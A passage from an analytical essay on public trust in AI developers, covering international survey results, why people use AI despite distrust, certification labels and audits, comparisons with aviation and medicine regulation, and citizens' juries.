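| United States | 34% | 33% | 64% |
| Japan | 30% | 47% | 31% |
| France | 26% | 33% | 49% |
| **32-country average** | **47%** | **51%** | **50%** |

Excitement about AI is a better guide to trust than nervousness, though South Koreans are excited about AI and don't trust the companies that use it. Nervousness can't explain the difference in trust, because Indians are about as nervous as Americans but more than twice as likely to trust companies with their data, while the Japanese are among the least nervous and trust companies even less than Americans do.

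Wealth is one possible explanation, and two surveys published in September, each covering 37 countries, partly support it. *Globally, More People Expect AI to Cause Job Loss Than Growth* (Lippert, 2026) reports that concern is especially widespread in high-income countries. *AI Optimism Globally Widespread Despite Uneven Use* (Diego-Rosell, 2026) found that optimism outweighed concern overall but that people in Western countries were very worried. Ipsos instead sees a divide between places where people are protecting the status quo and places where they want to change it. It also found that excitement about AI tends to go with a belief that AI will improve the country's economy.

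Another explanation is confidence in government. Stanford HAI reports that 81% of people in Singapore and 76% in Indonesia trust their own government to regulate AI responsibly. The American figure was 31%, the lowest of any country in the survey. Ipsos calls the United States an outlier, with low trust and high nervousness, and thinks the federal government's reluctance to regulate has added to the uncertainty.

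Experience with AI at work may also increase trust. The University of Melbourne and KPMG, an accounting firm, surveyed 48,340 people in 47 countries in a study that Stanford HAI summarises. More than 80% of employees in India, China and Nigeria regularly used AI at work, and their trust in it was similarly high. In most North American and European countries, about half did, and 40–48% trusted it. Indian employees were among the most likely to say their employer had an AI strategy, training and rules for responsible use. Training could increase trust, but employers might also invest more where staff already like the technology.

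Trust in foreign regulators seems to depend heavily on general attitudes to the country concerned. Pew Research Center's *Trust in the EU, U.S. and China to regulate use of AI* (2025) found that a median of 53% across 25 countries trusted the European Union to regulate AI effectively, compared with 37% for the United States and 27% for China. People who liked one of these powers were more likely to trust it on AI, and few respondents can have compared the three sets of rules. Pew's larger 2026 survey found that people in several places, including Pakistan, Malaysia and Bangladesh, trusted China more than its rivals, according to The News International's *Do people trust China more than the US on AI?* (2026).

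Some of the gap between countries may come from the surveys themselves. The Melbourne survey was online, and its Nigerian respondents were more urban and better educated than Nigerians in general, although the differences between countries remained after the researchers adjusted for age and education. People in China may hesitate to criticise their government to a stranger. Lau and Nugroho (2026) add in *How Gallup Developed Global Survey Questions About AI* that a question that is clear in one country can confuse people in another where fewer have used AI.

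### Why people use products from companies they distrust

In Navigator's October poll, 56% of Americans said they used AI every week, seven points more than in December. Among people with an unfavourable view of AI, 35% said they used it. Morning Consult's *AI Trust Report 2026* (2026) ranks AI as the tenth most distrusted of the 198 business categories it tracks, and reports that trust has fallen since October 2025 while use has continued to rise.

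The simplest reason is that AI is useful. In the Ipsos survey, 62% of workers said it had saved them time in the past year. Research World's *Trusting the Machine, Fearing the Consequences* (2026), which draws on a survey of 40,000 consumers, concludes that people trust AI enough to use it but remain uneasy about its effects on work, privacy and truth. These attitudes are compatible because a person can check whether a chatbot's recipe works, but not whether its developer would delay a profitable release. Morning Consult also found that most consumers trust themselves to use AI, so they may expect to notice its mistakes.

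People may also feel they have little choice about using AI. Ipsos found that a strong majority don't always trust AI tools but use them anyway, and suspects that many fear missing out or becoming irrelevant. For example, an office worker can't easily refuse to use AI when colleagues who use it finish their reports in half the time.

Giving up AI would also do little to protect people from what worries them most. In Navigator's poll, 75% were concerned about criminals and other bad actors using AI for things like cyberattacks. Someone who cancels a chatbot subscription is just as likely to lose their savings in an AI-assisted attack on their bank, so even a very worried person may reasonably keep subscribing to a product they find useful.

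### What distrust costs a developer

Suppose a developer has 10 million subscribers who each pay $20 a month, or $2.4 billion a year, and could save $100 million by skipping some safety work. Even if everyone found out, the developer would lose more than it saved only if more than 4% of subscribers left for a year. Millions of others could distrust the company without reducing its revenue, as long as they kept paying.

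Customers would also need to believe that some developers are more trustworthy than others, or they would have no reason to leave a careless one for a careful one. In the games between users and developers, trusting developers regardless of their conduct encouraged neglect. Distrusting them regardless of their conduct has much the same effect, because a developer can't win trust by behaving better. Most Americans don't know who runs OpenAI or Anthropic, so they are unlikely to know which has the better safety record.

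Ipsos' *Global Attitudes on AI 2026* (2026) found that 46% of respondents said they would trust a generative AI tool less if advertisers influenced its answers. But people who trust a tool less may not cancel it, and customers would find a weak test for dangerous capabilities much harder to notice than an advert.

Distrust probably has more effect through politics. Developers need data centres, which require local permission. In Quinnipiac's September poll, 72% of Americans said they would oppose a new data centre in their community, up from 65% in March. Claims Journal reports that many candidates from both parties campaigned against the expansion of AI. This opposition could cost the industry a great deal, but much of it is about electricity prices, which a developer can't address by testing its models for longer.

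### Is the distrust well placed?

Polls can't show whether AI developers deserve trust, but there are good reasons for caution. Most developers in the 2025 Transparency Index didn't publish risk tests alongside their models, and several have weakened their promises to stop. But Anthropic delayed a model because its safeguards weren't ready. If developers differ in how careful they are, people who give them all the same low rating are probably unfair to at least one.

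The international results suggest that many people trust these companies either too much or too little. Indians and Americans use many of the same AI products, yet 74% of Indians and 34% of Americans trust their data to companies that use AI. Local businesses and privacy laws may explain part of that gap, but the companies are probably not so much more trustworthy in India.

Someone who knows nothing about a developer can sensibly withhold trust at first, especially when a mistake could hurt people who can't protect themselves. This becomes a problem if good evidence of the developer's conduct can't change that person's mind.

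## What would give the public good reason for confidence?

Evidence about a developer can change someone's mind only if that person can find it, follow it and tell whether it is true. Anyone can download a system card, but few customers could follow one. METR's conclusions about Anthropic are easier to follow, but readers have to take them partly on trust because Anthropic redacted much of the evidence.

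### Two jobs for accountability

In the 2009 lecture *What makes a Good Auditor?*, O'Neill starts from the premise that nobody can directly make others trust them, because others decide whether to do so. To decide well whom to trust, people need evidence of honesty, competence and reliability. In daily life they get this by dealing with the same people repeatedly. With a distant institution whose work they don't understand, they have to rely on indirect signs, such as audits. Similarly, a shopper who knows little about computers can still judge the specification, brand and guarantee.

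Systems of accountability should therefore both give institutions a reason to behave well and help outsiders decide whom to trust. O'Neill thinks many fail at the second even when they manage the first. Her example is the consent form that a patient signs before treatment, which is often too complicated to understand. The signature protects the doctor from liability, but the patient might have trusted the doctor more after a short, honest explanation. Simplifying can also cause problems. School league tables are easy to read, but they treat exam marks in all subjects as equivalent, which many people doubt.

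O'Neill also notes that polls generally showed trust falling over the decades in which institutions became more accountable. This is weak evidence because, as she accepts, real malpractice could explain some of the fall, but her argument doesn't depend on the polls. In *A Point of View*, an article for the BBC, she applies the same reasoning to transparency, arguing that publishing information won't necessarily raise trust because many people won't find it, understand it or know whether to believe it.

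A 244-page system card has the same faults as a consent form, and a single letter grade for AI safety would have the same faults as a league table. A better option might be a few plain sentences on who tested the model for each serious danger and what they found, backed by a full report. O'Neill warns against "audit for the professionals, PR for the punters", so the short version would have to match the full report. A specialist could read both and object if the short version was misleading.

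### Is low trust the real problem?

Another view is that the public is too suspicious of AI, misses out on useful products and needs reassurance. Avin and colleagues warned that a general loss of trust would add "the harm of foregone benefits" to the harm that bad systems do. O'Neill also takes misplaced mistrust seriously, citing parents who refused the MMR vaccine and so exposed their own and other children to measles.

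Reassurance helps the public only if enough developers deserve it. Suppose a person gains 10 by using a careful developer's product and loses 60 by using a careless developer's, and 80% of developers are careful. A publicity campaign that persuades everyone to use whichever product they come across leaves each person worse off by 4 on average (0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 60). The campaign does good only if more than about 86% of developers are careful. Evidence that lets people tell the two kinds apart leaves each person better off by 8 on average, because people then use only the careful developers' products.

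The campaign might also reduce support for regulation. *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* found in a 2023 survey that Americans who trusted AI companies more were less inclined to support slowing AI development or banning some systems. The survey can't show which attitude caused the other, but a company that wanted to avoid new laws would have a reason to pay to reassure the public.

Most Americans use AI every week despite their distrust, so the worry about slow adoption also looks less urgent. The worry is stronger for particular uses, such as a diagnostic tool that patients refuse, but there too the remedy is good evidence that the tool works.

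### What labels do to trust

A certification label is one way to present an audit to people who will never read it. *Certification Labels for Trustworthy AI* (Scharowski, Benk and colleagues, 2023) tested an existing label, the Swiss Digital Trust Label. To get it, a company must pass an audit against 35 criteria covering security, data protection, reliability and fair treatment of users, and fix any faults the auditors find. The label lasts three years, and the company is audited twice more during that time.

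The researchers surveyed 302 people who matched the Swiss population by age and gender. Each participant chose one high-stakes use of AI (medical diagnosis, hiring or loan approval) and one low-stakes use (music, route planning or price comparison). They rated from 0 to 100 how much they would trust each system and how willing they would be to use it. They then learned about the label and rated the same systems again, this time as certified products.

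| Average rating out of 100 | Without the label | With the label |
|---|---|---|
| Trust, high stakes | 49.4 | 58.5 |
| Trust, low stakes | 66.7 | 73.3 |
| Willingness to use, high stakes | 52.9 | 61.3 |
| Willingness to use, low stakes | 71.5 | 76.2 |

The label had a larger effect where more was at stake, but people still trusted a certified system for diagnosis, hiring or loans less than an uncertified one for everyday choices. The true effect may be smaller than measured, because participants rated the same systems twice in a 15-minute survey and could probably guess what the researchers expected. The study also had no comparison group that rated the systems a second time without seeing the label.

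In interviews with 12 other people, some feared that the label could lead to "blind trust" because it didn't report how often an AI system was right. Only two of the 12 understood "fair user interaction" as the label's designers intended.

Who issues the label also matters. In *In seal we trust?*, Wischnewski, Krämer and colleagues (2024) found that seals generally made no difference to trust in an AI system, except that people who trusted the issuer trusted the system more. Participants most wanted verification of the system, but verification seals were the kind they understood least. Brundage and colleagues cite polling in which Americans preferred evaluation by independent experts to company self-assessment, and even to direct government testing.

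In the three studies reported in *Beyond Black Boxes* (2026), a simple label raised people's trust in AI systems and their intention to use them. Seeing labelled systems also made people trust unlabelled ones less. This gives developers a strong reason to seek certification, much as suspicion of developers that stay silent gives them a reason to publish. It could also hurt a careful small company that can't afford the audit.

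Trust ratings alone don't show whether people trust the right systems. Ventura, Katzke and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI*, criticise studies that ask for a general rating without comparing it with how well the system performs. An experiment with 644 people came closer to making that comparison by varying the reliability and certification of an AI system that participants used to identify bacterial infestations. According to OwnYourAI's *Certified But Imperfect*, a vendor's summary of the research, certification raised the average trust rating from 3.19 to 3.53 before people used the system and made them slightly less vigilant. After they used it, its reliability mattered much more. An unreliable system disappointed people more if it was certified, which lowered their trust. But certification also helped users of unreliable systems follow correct advice more often.

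All these experiments measured trust in an AI system. None tested whether a label or an audit makes people trust the developer, for example to delay a profitable release.

### When honesty lowers trust

Disclosing AI use can reduce trust, though this doesn't necessarily mean that developers should keep quiet. Oliver Schilke and Martin Reimann ran 13 experiments with more than 5,000 participants, and in every one, people trusted a person or organisation less after learning that they had used AI. *Disclosing AI use can backfire, research shows* (Ober, 2025) gives three of the results: students' trust in a professor who used AI for grading fell by 16%, investors' trust in firms whose adverts disclosed AI use fell by 18%, and clients' trust in graphic designers fell by 20%. Gentler wording, such as saying that a human had reviewed the work, didn't prevent the fall.

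These experiments concern people and organisations that use AI in their work, not developers that disclose the risks of their models. The difference matters because *The transparency dilemma*, by Schilke and Reimann, attributes the loss of trust to a perception that using AI is less legitimate. A professor who admits to using AI may seem to be taking a shortcut, whereas a developer that reports a dangerous test result has done work people expect of it.

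Trust in people fell further when someone else exposed their use of AI than when they admitted it themselves. If the same is true of safety failures, developers have a stronger reason to report their own before someone else does. And if honest disclosure does lower trust in a developer, the lower trust could be the right response to bad news.

### A certificate based on results

In July 2026 the Digital Trust Council published *Closing the AI Trust Gap*, which proposes independent certification based on what happens when people use an AI system. The paper compares ten existing laws, standards and schemes and finds that none requires evidence that a system benefits the people it is meant to serve. It rates only one of the ten, the Digital Trust Label from the Swiss study, as strong at giving buyers a signal they can use.

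The certifier would examine a whole system in use. For a hospital's appointment assistant, that would include the underlying model, the interface, the hospital's rules for staff, and what happened to patients over time. The certifier would look for benefits, such as patients getting appointments sooner, as well as harm. It would have to be free of conflicts of interest with the AI industry and publish its methods. Others would periodically check whether different certifiers reached consistent verdicts.

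Buyers would see a tier modelled on those of LEED, a four-level rating system for green buildings that a tenant can understand without knowing anything about insulation. At the lowest tier, the certifier would confirm evidence that many responsible companies already produce, such as safety tests, monitoring logs and incident records. Higher tiers would require progressively stronger evidence of good results. A hospital comparing two assistants could then see that one had met only the basic requirements, while the other had also helped patients elsewhere.

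The paper accepts that certification won't change much if buyers care mainly about price and convenience. It proposes building certificates into decisions that buyers, insurers and investors already make. It cites SOC 2, a voluntary audit of how companies protect customers' data, which became nearly compulsory once large customers refused to buy without it. Investors might also welcome certification. In a survey of 56 venture-capital practitioners, 73% thought that companies with stronger responsible AI practices were likely to do better financially, but only 14% rated their own ability to assess the risks as good. Connecticut has made a small start with a law, signed in June, that creates a pilot programme for independent organisations to check AI systems against goals set by the state.

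Evidence of results is most useful for frequent effects, like missed appointments, and much less useful for rare disasters. If a model had a 20% chance each year of contributing to a disaster, it would still have about a 50% chance of a clean record after three years. Certifying a frontier model would therefore also require dangerous-capability tests and inspections of safeguards.

Counting benefits could also let a model's usefulness to customers offset its danger to bystanders, as in the FRONTIER Act's test. The proposal requires every certified system to meet a minimum standard on risk, so the seriousness of this problem depends largely on whether that standard protects bystanders.

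### Could a label raise trust and leave safety unchanged?

In the Swiss study, the label raised trust by up to nine points even though the AI systems were imaginary, so no auditor had examined them.

A safety label's value depends on what share of dangerous systems the certifier rejects. Suppose a buyer thinks a system is equally likely to be safe or dangerous, and the certifier approves 95% of safe systems. If it also approves 80% of dangerous ones, the label should raise the buyer's confidence that the system is safe from 50% to only 54%. If it approves 10% of dangerous ones, the same label should raise that confidence to 90%.

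Supporters of labels can reply that people don't believe every label, since the issuer matters, and that users lose trust in a certified product that performs badly. This is a good reply for faults that users notice, but it is much weaker when a model helps criminals attack someone else, because the customer may never find out.

Earning a trust label can force a company to improve. Applicants for the Digital Trust Label have to fix faults before they get it, and if customers avoid unlabelled products, companies have a reason to make the effort. For this to work, some applicants have to fail, and a company that gets worse has to lose the label. Certifiers could help buyers judge how strict the certification is by publishing how many applicants they refused and which certified systems later caused harm.

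### Why people board planes and swallow pills

Few people can judge an aircraft or a drug for themselves, but aviation and medicines both have institutions that can give the public confidence. Biały, Elliot and Meckin (2025), in *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors*, reviewed 251 studies of attitudes to AI and found that trust depends on institutions and circumstances as well as on the technology. For example, a patient may trust an AI diagnosis partly because they trust the health service.

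| | Aviation | Medicines | Frontier AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Before sale** | A regulator certifies each aircraft design | A regulator approves each new drug after clinical trials | Neither the US nor the EU requires approval |
| **When something goes wrong** | An independent agency investigates and publishes the cause | Companies must report serious side effects, and regulators look for patterns | The developer usually investigates itself or chooses who does |
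| **Withdrawal** | Regulators can ground every aircraft of one type | Regulators can withdraw approval | The EU can require withdrawal; the US has ordered it once, by letter; nobody can recall an open-weight model |
| **Record** | Decades of flights | Trials on thousands of people, then years of use | Often only months for a particular model |

In the United States, the National Transportation Safety Board investigates air accidents. It doesn't approve aircraft and can't fine anyone, so it has no earlier decision of its own to defend. AI has no equivalent body. METR investigated Anthropic's incidents this year because Anthropic asked it to.

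Commercial aviation also has a long record of improving safety. Arnold Barnett of MIT and a colleague estimated that the risk of death on a commercial flight fell from one in 350,000 boardings in 1968–1977 to one in 13.7 million in 2018–2022. AI developers replace their models too often for any one model to build up such a record, but a company could build one if an outside body counted its incidents the same way every year.

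Neither sector deserves complete confidence. Two Boeing 737 MAX crashes killed 346 people within five months in 2018 and 2019. The American regulator had let Boeing's own employees do much of the certification work, and it grounded the plane only after most other countries had. But it then kept the plane grounded for 20 months, and investigators published what had gone wrong. Passengers benefited from this without needing to understand the faulty software.

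A medicine can also pass the required trials and turn out to be dangerous, as the painkiller Vioxx did. It went on sale in 1999, and its maker withdrew it in 2004 when a later trial showed that it increased the risk of heart attacks and strokes. Millions of people had taken it by then. Researchers found the danger by comparing patients who took the drug with similar patients who didn't, and few AI products have had a test like that.

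AI could catch up in some of these areas faster than in others. A legislature could create an independent investigator and a clear power of withdrawal within a year or two. A long safety record would take much more time to build, and drug-style trials can't measure the chance of a catastrophe that has never happened.

### Asking the public

Experts can estimate how dangerous a model is, but they have no special authority to decide how much danger other people should accept. *Closing the AI Trust Gap* notes that the people most affected by AI have the least say in existing schemes, and argues that they should help define what counts as a benefit. One way to consult them is a citizens' jury, in which a small group chosen to reflect the population hears from experts, discusses the evidence and makes recommendations.

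In 2019 Britain's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office, helped set up two such juries, in Coventry and Manchester. Each had 18 members and met for five days. They considered whether an AI system should be as accurate as possible even if nobody could explain its decisions, or easier to explain but less accurate. Most jurors put accuracy first for diagnosing strokes and matching kidneys to patients, but jurors gave much more weight to explanations for selecting job applicants and deciding how to deal with offenders.

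The regulator acted on this in 2020, when it published guidance with the Alan Turing Institute, a research centre, advising organisations to fit their explanations to the setting. The guidance isn't legally binding, and it was addressed mainly to organisations that use AI, not to developers of frontier models. The juries probably had an influence because the regulator had asked them a question it needed to answer anyway.

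In 2023 the developer Anthropic tried something similar with the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit. They asked about 1,000 Americans to propose and vote on principles for a chatbot, and Anthropic trained an experimental model on the results. In 2024 it added one principle from this work, on respect for disability rights, to the rules for its Claude 3 models. But Anthropic chose the question and decided which answers to use. It didn't ask the participants how much risk they would accept or when it should delay a release.

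Juries could also help with the problem O'Neill raises, that ordinary people can't assess some of the evidence they are given. Eighteen people with five days can read an audit report and question the auditor, which millions of customers will never do. If the government convened a jury to examine the first audits under the Accord, other people might reasonably give some weight to its verdict. The organisers would need to be independent, because whoever picks the expert witnesses can influence the result.

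### Signs that trust is better placed

O'Neill criticises polls for asking about whole professions, when people need to judge particular cases. The same criticism applies to polls about "AI companies". Suppose 30% of people trust each of two developers. Auditors then find that the first kept its safety promises and the second skipped its tests. A year later, 45% trust the first and 15% trust the second. Average trust is still 30%, so a poll about the industry would show no change, even though people now judge both companies much more accurately.

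Pollsters could detect this by asking about each developer separately, naming a specific task and letting people say they don't know. They would also need to check that differences in trust follow the developers' conduct, because they might instead reflect fame or politics. If one developer weakens a safety promise, trust in that developer should fall more than trust in its rivals, and should recover if the developer repairs the damage.

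Other signs would come from how people behave. Business customers might write audit results into their contracts and leave a developer that lost its certificate. Insurers might charge careful developers less. More of the people who trust a developer might be able to give a true reason, for example, that an outside team tested the model they use.

Researchers could test this more directly by showing some people a favourable audit of a real developer and others an unfavourable one, then asking both groups how far they trust the company to report a dangerous test result. If both groups gave the same answer, the audits would not be helping the public decide whether to trust the company. If trust rose after the favourable audit but didn't fall after the unfavourable one, the audits would be serving as advertising for the company.
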